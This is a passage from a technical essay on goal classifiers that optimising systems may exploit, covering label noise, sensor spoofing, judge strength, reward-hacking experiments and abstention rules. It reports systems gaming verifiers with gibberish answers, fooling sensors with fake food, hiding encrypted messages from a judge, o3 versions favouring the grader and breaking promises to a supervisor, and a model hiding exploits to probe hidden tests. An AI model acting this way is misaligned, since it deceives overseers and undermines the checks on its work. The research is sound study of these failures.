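Real outcomes may also occupy a tiny part of the space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a classifier can resist small changes only if the data are concentrated in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, looked for such concentration in images of seeds and food and in AI-generated images. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box containing all its images. At 96 by 96 pixels, the box for a typical class of seeds took up about 1 part in 10^35,000 of the space of possible images. One well-known theorem about unavoidable errors then gives a probability below zero, so it is uninformative for these images.

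They nevertheless found that larger images were easier to attack. Their 192 networks covered four designs, four types of training or defence, four image sizes and three image collections. For one design, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool the network on 90% of the seed images fell tenfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result about spheres a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

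A narrow accepted region could avoid the problem even when failures are normally distributed. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, suppose the classifier accepts only outcomes within 20 standard deviations of the centre. A typical failure is then about 80 standard deviations from the nearest accepted outcome, but the false-acceptance rate is roughly 1 in 10^4,900. A calibration set of any realistic size would contain no accepted failures. The same would probably be true for a classifier with a false-acceptance rate of 1 in a trillion and accepted failures 7 standard deviations away, so the builder would need another reason to believe that the region is narrow.

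A commenter on Arbital suggested that training on adversarial examples may produce more conservative boundaries. Ford and colleagues found that such training made a model more resistant to small changes in its inputs, but the model was 55% accurate on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 86% for an ordinary model. Resistance to small changes therefore doesn't imply accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

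### Labels that are wrong at random

Calibration also depends on people labelling the failures correctly. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) cites an estimate that about 5% of labels in real-world databases are wrong, and examines how such errors affect the umbrella algorithm. Suppose a share ε (epsilon) of the burritos labelled as failures are really successes, and that these are a random selection of successes. If the classifier accepts a share F of true failures and a share T of true successes, the share of labelled failures that it accepts is

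(1 − ε) × F + ε × T.

If some good burritos in the calibration data are labelled as bad, the measured false-acceptance rate is higher than the true rate, F, because a useful classifier accepts successes more often than failures. A builder who keeps the measured rate below α therefore also keeps F below α. The classifier becomes stricter than it needs to be, because it has to reject many of the mislabelled good burritos.

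The effect can be large. The table uses the earlier bell curves, in which failures have mean 0, successes have mean 2 and both have a standard deviation of 1. It sets α at 5% and ignores sampling error.

| Successes among labelled failures | True false-acceptance rate | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 48% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 61% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 76% |

Mistakes in the other direction harm the calibration less. If labellers mark some bad burritos as good purely at random, the calibration set shrinks but still represents bad burritos in general.

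The 2021 work proposes a correction. Let η (eta) be the share of true failures among labelled successes, and let A₀ and A₁ be the shares of labelled failures and labelled successes that the classifier accepts. The true false-acceptance rate is

F = [(1 − η) × A₀ − ε × A₁] ÷ (1 − ε − η).

The adjusted umbrella algorithm uses this relationship to lower the threshold without exceeding the limit. It sets aside some of the data to estimate the size of the correction and accounts for sampling error when choosing the rank.

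The user has to supply values for ε and η that are no higher than the true ones. In the example with bell curves, if the user assumes that 5% of the labelled failures are really successes but all the labels are correct, the correction raises the true false-acceptance rate to 8.4%, above the 5% limit. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* shows that even estimates that are correct on average don't preserve the guarantee, since they are too high in some samples. If the user's values are much too low, the guarantee holds but the classifier still rejects many successes unnecessarily.

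*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, published in 2026, estimates the amount of mislabelling from the data and can handle more than two classes. It first shows that the amount of mislabelling can't be estimated without further assumptions. For example, suppose 5% of the labelled failures look exactly like good burritos. They may be good burritos with the wrong label, or 5% of bad burritos may look exactly like good ones. The data are the same in both cases, but lowering the threshold is safe only in the first.

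The 2026 method assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of known features, plus a constant. The two bell curves satisfy this, because the logarithm of their ratio is 2x − 2. If the assumption holds and none of the features is redundant, the method can recover both the amount of mislabelling and the true classes. In simulations, its classifier came close to the ideal one. But if 5% of failures looked exactly like successes, the ratio would no longer have this form, so for these bell curves the assumption rules out the second explanation in advance.

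### Failures that look like successes

Both methods also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether an outcome is truly a success or a failure. Under this assumption, a labeller is as likely to approve an obviously cold burrito as one containing a tasteless poison. But people make most of their mistakes on failures that look like successes.

Suppose that out of 1,000 bad burritos, 980 are cold and 20 contain a poison that nobody can see or taste. The labellers reject every cold burrito and approve every poisoned one, so the calibration failures are all cold. If the classifier accepts 5% of cold burritos, it appears to meet a 5% limit on false positives. But it was trained on labels that mark the poisoned burritos as successes. If it accepts all of those, it accepts 49 + 20 = 69 of the 1,000 bad burritos, or 6.9%.

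The excess over the limit is small only because poison is rare in this collection. If an optimiser finds that poisoned burritos are the easiest to get accepted, everything it serves could be poisoned. Labelling the burritos it serves wouldn't correct the classifier, because the same labellers would approve them again.

If good and poisoned burritos produce the same distribution of camera images, a classifier that receives only those images must accept both at the same rate. To accept no more than 1% of the poisoned burritos, it would have to reject at least 99% of the good ones. Better training can't change this, because the images don't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

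Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, gives the example of a system that learns about strawberries through a webcam. If its concept of a strawberry applies to the pixels rather than the object that caused them, the system could achieve its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

Taylor and colleagues consider a system with more elaborate sensors. It has to put food in a room, and it learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is present. The training data fit both the goal of providing food and the goal of fooling all three, so the system might make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. Better sensors would make the deception harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that improving them would work against a highly capable system.

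Letting the classifier use the system's internal model of the world would help, because the model could represent the difference between food and a convincing fake. But the labels would still have to identify the right concept. "There is a sandwich in the room" and "the sensors report a sandwich" may agree on every example. There would then be no data on the cases where they disagree, and the Neyman-Pearson method does not specify how to classify them.

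Taylor and colleagues suggest using predictions about later observations to tell the concepts apart. A person first puts a real sandwich in the room, and the system records the state of its model as the goal state G. It then rates any other state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

where φ (phi) reduces a state to a short list of numbers that help to predict future observations. The rating is highest when these numbers match those of the goal state. A printed picture of a sandwich gets a low rating, because moving the camera would reveal the paper, whereas a real sandwich would still look like one.

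This can fail if the system connects its sensors to a virtual world that always shows a sandwich. All its future observations might then match those from a room with real food. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly over time. Just before entering the virtual world, the system could still have discovered that there was no sandwich, so its state at that point should be far from G. If φ can't jump, the next state should be far from G too. They describe this as an idea that needs more work and report no experiment.

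The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later took a different approach. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* looks for the reason a model predicts that certain sensor readings will occur together, and uses that reason to locate the underlying object. The example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules, where a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. ARC chose this setting because it is much simpler than real physics, where the corresponding task would be to find a strawberry in a model of quantum fields.

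### How strong a judge has to be

A judge who can examine new outcomes might make some of these problems easier. In his 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano distinguished between two ways to define a burrito. The builder can give the system examples and hope it extends the concept to new cases as the user intended, an approach Christiano felt hopeless about. Or the builder can define a burrito as anything a particular judge would identify as one, given enough time. The judge must be a process that somebody can actually run.

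With such a judge, the builder no longer depends on a fixed set of labels. If the system starts making an unfamiliar kind of burrito, the judge can label some of them. Christiano therefore expected a learner to find the concept "definitely a burrito" by itself, because making only definite burritos would earn it a high reward. Researchers then wouldn't need to build in a conservative concept, except perhaps to understand the learner better.

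Yudkowsky objected that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal judge. The definition might have to refer to idealised human advisers who could detect any poison that people would find with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that no system could tamper with or deceive. A system might seize its reward channel, or use poisons that the machine's builders didn't know about.

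Christiano replied that the main question is how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the system that makes the burritos. If the judge evaluated only 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times the producer's resources on each one and still increase total resource use by only half. Christiano said he wasn't certain, and that simply asking the judge to evaluate the burrito wouldn't be enough. He expected that some strategy would let the judge succeed, and called finding it the biggest open problem for his approach.

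Occasional checks can work well as a training signal, because a system that often makes bad burritos will lose reward. They give much less protection against a single disaster. If the judge checks 1% of burritos at random, the first poisoned one has a 99% chance of being served unchecked. A user who can't accept even one such failure would need every burrito checked before it is served. With a judge that uses 50 times the producer's resources, the whole process would take 51 times the resources of production alone.

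Giving the judge more resources may also not be enough. Taylor and colleagues, crediting Christiano, note that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A fairly simple system could copy a novel and disguise the wording, and a much cleverer reader might not notice without the original to compare it with. Another could hide an encrypted message in the least significant bits of a picture. Those bits would look random in an ordinary picture, and so would the encrypted message. Without the key, the judge has no effective way to tell the two pictures apart, even if it is more intelligent than the system that made them.

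Christiano suggests having the system produce a report along with each outcome. For a novel, the report could list the works it copies or refers to, and training would reward the system for an informative report even when its contents lowered the novel's rating. Taylor and colleagues say it isn't clear what form such reports should take in general. A list of sources could expose a copied novel, but it wouldn't reveal a message hidden in a picture, and the designers may not have thought of other offences that a report would need to reveal.

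## Experiments in which systems are optimised against a goal classifier

Researchers have trained robots, game-playing agents and language models to produce outcomes that a classifier accepts, and then checked how many of those outcomes were real successes. None of the experiments below used a Neyman-Pearson threshold with a stated α and δ, so they give only indirect evidence about such classifiers. Several report the classifier's accuracy on ordinary data before optimisation, so readers can check whether high accuracy there predicts high accuracy on the outcomes the optimiser finds.

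### Robots that learn from pictures of success

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gradually favours the ones that earn more reward. A robot's reward can come from a classifier that has learned to tell pictures of the finished task from other pictures. Fu, Singh and colleagues tried this in simulation in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018). They trained their basic classifier on examples of success and an equal number of states that a randomly moving robot had reached, then kept it fixed while the robot trained against it.

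The results were poor. A four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its goal ended up 2.7 metres away on average in one version of the task and 3.9 metres away in another. A robot acting at random reaches few of the states that a trained one can reach, so the classifier's training data included few of the failures that mattered.

Their alternative, VICE, keeps adding the states that the robot visits as new negative examples:

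1. The robot acts for a while according to its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.
2. The classifier trains to tell the user's examples of success from the states the robot has just visited.
3. The robot trains against the updated classifier, and the cycle repeats.

If the robot finds a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, it returns there often. The state then becomes a common negative example, and the classifier learns to reject it. The formula for the classifier's output has a similar effect:

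D = p ÷ (p + π),

where p is the learned score for an action in a given situation and π is the probability that the robot chooses that action. With p at 0.2, an action that the robot chooses 5% of the time gets an output of 0.8. If the robot starts to choose it 60% of the time, the output falls to 0.25 unless the examples of success support a higher p.

The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs. The last column is for a robot that received a reward of 1 inside the true goal region and 0 elsewhere.

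| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Error-free reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a small maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking to a goal on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with a robotic arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the error-free reward on two of the tasks, so avoiding false acceptances can't be its only advantage. A score that rises as the robot approaches the goal guides the robot before it first succeeds, which a correct yes-or-no verdict can't do. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) points out that a VICE classifier can lose this advantage if it separates goal states from visited states too accurately. To prevent this, its method blurs the boundary during training, for example by blending and cropping images. A Neyman-Pearson classifier's verdict is also yes or no, so a robot might learn very slowly from it.

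Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, moved these experiments to a real robotic arm with a camera. They gave it 80 pictures of success for each task and added a step in which the program, at regular intervals, asked the user whether the unlabelled state with the highest score was a success. They also tried the common approach of asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain, but it worked less well. Their explanation is that only states with high scores can be false acceptances, and those are the errors a robot exploits.

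| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from ten trials, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Still, the difference from the fixed classifier is large, and the user answered only 25 to 75 questions per task, covering less than 0.5% of the states the robot visited.

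Adding visited states improves the classifier but doesn't provide a false-positive guarantee. The robot's failures change in every round, so the builder would need a new calibration set each time. With α and δ at 5%, each set would need at least 59 randomly chosen failures. The mug experiment used 25 labels in total, and the program chose those states for their high scores.

The negatives in VICE also cannot serve as calibration data without further labelling. VICE labels every state the robot visits as a failure, even when the robot has done the task correctly, so many of the negatives are successes once the robot is good at its task.

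The classifier also cannot learn to reject a wrongly accepted state until the robot has reached it. This is acceptable when the mistake is a misplaced mug, but not when it is a poisoned burrito, unless the robot makes its mistakes in simulation.

### A classifier with 98% precision

Instead of training a success classifier from nothing, builders can now start from a vision-language model, which has already learned to match images with text. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Sukai Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted such models to three games. The classifier compared an agent's recent behaviour with a written instruction, such as to climb down a ladder, and the agent earned more reward for a closer match.

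In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, one classifier had a precision of 98% on test examples, so about 2% of the matches it accepted were wrong. (That precision may be unreliable. Combined with the reported share of true matches accepted, it gives an F1 score of 0.98, but the reported F1 score is 0.85.) An agent trained with this classifier scored 10.8. The same kind of agent scored 16.8 without a classifier, and 19.7 with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

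False acceptances were not the only cause, because the instructions for Crafter followed a fixed order and didn't cover events such as a zombie attack, so an agent could do badly by following them correctly. Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game, provides clearer evidence about false acceptances. The agent was supposed to fetch a key and leave the room, but the classifier also rewarded it for falling off cliffs.

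The classifiers also gave high scores to examples that Sukai Huang and colleagues had spoiled by reversing the video, adding "do not" to the instruction or swapping the order of two steps. Huang and colleagues had already used similar examples as negatives in training, but this had not solved the problem.

To compare false acceptances with misses, Sukai Huang and colleagues took a classifier with access to the game's internal data and introduced errors. One version ignored a certain percentage of the subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small, one-time reward at a certain percentage of locations on the map. The false rewards reduced the final score more than missing rewards did. A map has many more wrong locations than subgoals, so the same error rate produces many more false acceptances than misses. The researchers add that genuine rewards were extremely rare in their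 tasks, which may exaggerate the harm from false ones.

Their remedy resembles a Neyman-Pearson threshold, but it ranks the calibration scores of successes. Its α therefore limits misses and not false acceptances. An agent receives one reward when its score passes the threshold, and the program reduces that reward if the classifier has been accepting the same instruction too often:

reward = 1 − share of recent time steps at which the classifier accepted the instruction.

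If the classifier classifies the agent as climbing a ladder 70% of the time, the reward for climbing one falls to 0.3. This adjustment needs no new labels, but it also penalises an agent that really does climb ladders all the time.

The table shows how one of the agents scored with an exploration bonus, with and without the classifier.

| Game | Bonus only | Bonus and original classifier | Bonus and corrected classifier |
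|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.267 |
| Navigation in Minigrid | 55.5 | 17.3 | 57.7 |
| Crafter | 19.7 | 10.4 | 11.0 |

The correction prevented most of the damage in Minigrid, but Montezuma's Revenge was the only environment where the agent gained much from having a classifier.

### Programs that pass their tests

Resampling is a weaker form of optimisation because the system doesn't learn from the verdicts. A language model writes programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl and colleagues, who made the earlier argument that false acceptances cap its accuracy, also measured the effect on two collections of programming exercises. They used each exercise's original tests as the classifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether a program was correct.

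The original tests in one collection accepted every correct program from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and 25% of its incorrect ones. The model's attempts succeeded 87% of the time on the easier 58% of exercises and 13% of the time on the rest. If the model stops at the first program that passes the tests, these figures imply the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Incorrect program | No program |
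|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

The tests are equally strict on every attempt, but the model soon finishes most of the easy exercises, so its later attempts are mainly at hard ones, where most of the programs that pass are wrong. If an incorrect program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts take no time or compute. If an incorrect program does ten times as much harm, the model shouldn't try at all.

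Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for an incorrect program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. Some other models could make many more attempts before the risk outweighed the benefit, at least when the penalty was low, but the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Weaker models generally had a larger share of incorrect programs among those that passed, and many of them couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, however many attempts they made.

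One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect program also rounded fractions down to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The resampling process did not target this gap. Programs that passed by mistake also tended to be worse at things the tests didn't measure, such as following instructions for naming variables.

### Training a language model against a verifier

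In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the classifier is usually a verifier that compares the model's final answer with a known solution. A rule-based verifier uses handwritten rules and may reject 45° because the solution is written as π/4. A model-based verifier uses a language model to judge whether the two answers agree, which recognises more equivalent answers but introduces new mistakes.

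In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Yuzhen Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of several verifiers and then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, against them. Some verifiers combined rules with a model that rechecked only the answers the rules had rejected. During training, the researchers periodically had GPT-4o judge a sample of answers independently. In an earlier check, GPT-4o's judgements had agreed closely with human judgements.

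| Verifier | Share of accepted answers that were correct, before training | Share of correct answers accepted, before training | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | Stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement |
| Rules and a small general model | 98.6% | 96.8% | Stayed close |
| Rules and the same small model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 98.3% | 97.3% | Diverged after about 450 steps |
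| Rules and general-verifier, a model built for verification | 99.4% | 98.7% | No sign of exploitation |
| Rules and xVerify, which gives a verdict without written reasoning | 99.2% | 97.7% | Stayed close |

Before training, the small general model and its fine-tuned version were almost equally accurate. The published figures suggest that both combinations accepted only a few per cent of incorrect answers, and so might have met a 5% false-positive limit. During training, however, only the fine-tuned version failed. The reward it gave suddenly rose while GPT-4o's rating fell steeply, because Qwen had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish.

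The accuracy test used answers from language models that were trying to solve the problems. An answer consisting of a single brace would be extremely rare among those, but reinforcement learning made such answers common.

Qwen's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with the small general model. With the fine-tuned version, the score peaked at 55.6 and later collapsed. On general science questions, the fine-tuned verifier's reward eventually exceeded GPT-4o's rating by about 0.2, so roughly a fifth of the answers were wrongly rewarded. Qwen's score on a science benchmark fell slightly, from 36.4% before training to 35.9% after.

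Most of the runs, though, improved the model considerably. The rules accepted only 47% of correct answers to the science questions, yet Qwen's score on the benchmark rose to 41.4%. It reached 45.0% with general-verifier, which rejected fewer correct answers. Training can therefore improve a model even when the classifier rejects more than half of the correct answers, although these rejections reduce the improvement. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier becomes much more important when answers are difficult to check.

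Yuzhen Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of trick answer. The small general model accepted 24% of answers consisting of empty symbols, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version. They suspect that the general model's training run survived because Qwen wasn't capable enough to exploit the weakness, in which case the same verifier could fail against a stronger model or in a longer run. xVerify accepted at most about 1% of any of the main kinds of trick answer, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's rating throughout training. These results are better evidence of a robust verifier than survival alone, but they cover only one optimiser and the tricks that the researchers thought to test.

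A direct test of a Neyman-Pearson verifier could use almost the same design. The builder would choose α and δ, use incorrect answers to set the threshold, and measure the false-acceptance rate again on the incorrect answers from each stage of training.

### Rewards that rise and then fall

A reward model gives a score instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, usually by predicting which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, so that the researchers could measure true quality cheaply. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models against the imitations using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. With either method, optimising past a certain point reduced the gold-standard score.

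For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold-standard score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A model that goes half that distance already gets 85% of the greatest possible gain. One that goes twice the distance keeps 61% of it, and at about 2.7 times the distance the whole gain is gone. Stopping early therefore costs little, but outside such an experiment there is no gold-standard model to show where the peak is.

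More data would presumably help, but the 2022 study found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the amount of data, so a builder can't use its results to calculate how many extra labels would postpone the decline by a given amount. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the lack of such a rule as a gap in the earlier work.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same kind of curve fits their results well when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

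These curves can't be converted into a false-acceptance rate because they describe average quality. The average can rise even as terrible answers become more common, and it can fall without any answer being terrible.

### Models that aim to please the grader

Qwen probably found the lone brace by trial and error. A more capable model could work out what its grader, the program that scores its answers, is likely to accept, and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this, using four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

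A model that tries to help users and one that tries to please the grader behave alike when users and the grader prefer the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart just by observing each version's behaviour. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote in the style they had been taught the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'. Other pairs of documents described conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership or EU law.

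Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations but mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

The same method showed an effect on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

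| What the model believed the grader rewarded | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after seeing those about finishing the task, so those documents hadn't taught it to cheat. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour more. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

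The graders' preferences in this study were fictional, and nobody measured a classifier's error rate before and after training. The results still matter for a goal classifier, because a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may change its behaviour as soon as those beliefs change. It wouldn't need thousands of rewarded attempts to find which failures the classifier accepts, and a classifier that had worked well until then could start to receive very different inputs.

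A model can also try to learn more about its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

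## Classifiers that refuse unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that must accept or reject every input has to guess when given a lone brace or a burrito unlike any in its training data. It could instead abstain, giving no verdict and leaving the input to a person or a safe default. Each refusal takes some of the user's time or loses them a usable burrito, so we need to know which inputs to refuse and what those refusals guarantee.

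### Refusing what the search has made common

A search can do harm by turning a rare mistake into a frequent one. One abstention rule therefore compares how common an input was in training with how common it is about to be. Let p_train(x) be the probability of input x in the training data, and let p_test(x) be a forecast of the probability that x comes next. Let c(x) be the harm from relying on the classifier's verdict on x. Nobody knows c, but suppose it averages at most 1 over the training distribution. The system relies on the verdict with probability

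u(x) = min{1, d × p_train(x) ÷ p_test(x)}

and otherwise abstains. The user chooses d.

Because p_test(x) × u(x) is never more than d × p_train(x),

expected harm from verdicts = Σ p_test(x) × u(x) × c(x) ≤ d × Σ p_train(x) × c(x) ≤ d.

This holds for every cost function that meets the assumption. The rule can't allow a larger u(x), because all the harm might come from a single input, with c(x) = 1/p_train(x) there and zero elsewhere. The training average is then 1, and the expected harm exceeds d whenever u(x) exceeds d × p_train(x) ÷ p_test(x).

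Suppose a burrito made up one in a million training inputs, but the robot's search has raised its probability to 1 in 100. With d at 10, the system uses the verdict with probability 10 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻², or 1 in 1,000. It always uses the verdict on an input that is up to ten times as common as in training, and always refuses an input that had no chance of appearing in training.

To apply this to false acceptances, let c(x) be 1 if x is an accepted failure and 0 otherwise. If the failures in the training distribution resemble those used for calibration, the average of c is at most α, and the bound becomes dα. This is the earlier density-ratio bound, wα, except that the system now limits w to d by abstaining.

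In the earlier best-of-100 search, every proposal is a failure and the classifier accepts 1% of them. Without abstention, the search delivers an accepted failure 63% of the time. With d at 10, the system starts refusing some outputs at about the 97.7th percentile of scores, where the search makes outputs ten times as common as they would be without it. The probability of delivering an accepted failure falls to 10%, which is exactly dα, and the system abstains 67% of the time.

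The best d depends on the loss assigned to a refusal. Suppose the average loss from a verdict in training is 1 and the loss from a refusal is 50. In the same search, refusing everything gives a loss of 50, while relying on every verdict could give a loss of up to 100. The worst-case total loss is lowest, at about 43, when d is 13.5.

For a long series of inputs, the builder can replace p_test(x) with the expected number of times x appears, and d then limits the total expected harm. If the robot makes 1,000 burritos and the suspicious one appears ten times on average, the system has a one-in-a-million chance of relying on the verdict on that burrito each time it appears.

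All of this depends on an accurate forecast. If the search produces some inputs 100 times as often as forecast, the bound can rise to 100d. Forecasting a capable optimiser's inputs partly means predicting which of the classifier's mistakes it will find, and a builder who could do that might correct them instead.

The calculation also assumes that the system's decisions don't affect later inputs, but a refusal may prompt the robot to try again. If the robot submits the same burrito 1,000 times, and each time the system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of relying on the verdict, there is a 63% chance that it does so at least once. The system could remember its first choice and repeat it for identical inputs, but the robot could still get a new random choice by altering the burrito slightly.

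If inputs include timestamps, every new input has a later date than anything in the training data, so its training probability is zero and the system refuses everything. The builder can delete the date, but then has to decide which other differences to ignore. If the remaining description doesn't distinguish a poisoned burrito from a safe one, the guarantee no longer covers poison, because the same description can fit a safe burrito in training and a poisoned one later.

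The rule has other weaknesses. It assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate verdicts, so it can miss two verdicts that are dangerous only in combination. It uses evidence from just one training distribution, even if the classifier has done well on several. And unless an input's training probability is zero, the system sometimes relies on the verdict, however suspicious the input is. Random choice is a good defence against a worst-case cost function, but serving a suspicious burrito one time in a thousand is hard to accept.

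### Refusing ambiguous inputs

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, from 2026, also lets a classifier abstain, but for a different reason. When successes and failures overlap, it may be impossible to classify every input while keeping both false acceptances and misses as rare as the user wants. The method therefore rejects inputs that score below a lower threshold, accepts those that score above a higher one, and abstains in between.

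A classifier that can refuse inputs can be required to limit its error rates among the inputs it decides, separately for each class. Suppose that out of 1,000 failures, the classifier rejects 380, accepts 20 and leaves 600 undecided. Its selective false-acceptance rate is 20 in 400, or 5%, although it accepts only 2% of all failures. The selective miss rate is the share of decided successes that the classifier rejects. Counting only decided cases prevents a classifier from looking accurate just because it rarely decides. The ordinary false-acceptance rate, which counts all failures, can't be higher than the selective rate, so a limit on the selective rate also limits the ordinary one.

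To set the thresholds, the method checks every pair against labelled calibration data from both classes, then combines the decisions of all the pairs that pass. Checking more pairs makes it more likely that a pair with too high an error rate passes by chance. The method calculates the probability that any such pair could pass and sets the pass mark accordingly, so it doesn't have to divide δ by the number of pairs. Both selective rates are then within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

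The simulations include the two bell curves used earlier, with means 2 standard deviations apart. With both limits at 10%, a classifier built from the true distributions would leave 19% of cases undecided. With 500 calibration examples per class, the method left 42% undecided. The undecided share can be much larger when the classes are hard to separate. One test used records of 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years.

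| Limit on both selective error rates | Average share of people left undecided |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

At the 20% limit, the method classified nobody in 570 of 1,000 random splits of the data.

The guarantee applies to each class separately, so it still holds when the proportion of successes changes. It no longer holds when what the failures look like changes, so it doesn't cover failures that an optimiser selects. In the bell-curve example, the ideal classifier abstains on scores between about 0.6 and 1.4, but accepts x = 10 because an extreme score counts as a clear case. An optimiser that pushes the score upwards therefore passes through the undecided range and into scores that the classifier accepts.

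### Answering only when the candidates agree

Online learning doesn't assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution. At each step, the learner receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen, predicts its label and is then told the correct one. For some families of rules, the total number of mistakes is bounded however long this continues. But the bound doesn't determine when the mistakes happen, so a learner that makes only ten mistakes in its lifetime can still make one on a critical decision, such as whether to serve the poisoned burrito.

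*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes that "no single mistake is too costly". Trial and error requires this assumption because the system has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. The paper proposes giving the system a supervisor it can ask before it acts.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this into a strict standard. The learner must either answer correctly or reply "I don't know", in which case it receives the label. The probability that it gives any wrong answer during a run must be at most δ. An adversary can choose every input, so changing the distribution doesn't weaken the guarantee.

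The simplest method works like the earlier one for learning a verifier, except that the learner refuses to answer whenever its remaining candidate rules disagree. A list of m candidates therefore leads to at most m − 1 refusals. In one example, a bar has ten regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to prevent it. There are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 refusals before it can predict whether there will be a fight on any evening. Memorising the outcome for each possible group of customers could take 1,024 refusals.

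The correct rule must again be on the list. A longer list makes that more likely, but it can lead to far more refusals. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe a burrito, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is poisonous. Until the learner finds the poisonous combination, it must refuse every one it hasn't seen, up to 1,048,575 times.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show how much a few mistakes would save. Their learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates when the minority is small, and refuses when it is large. A mistake then eliminates nearly all the candidates at once. With k mistakes allowed, the number of refusals is at most

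(k + 1) × m^(1/(k + 1)).

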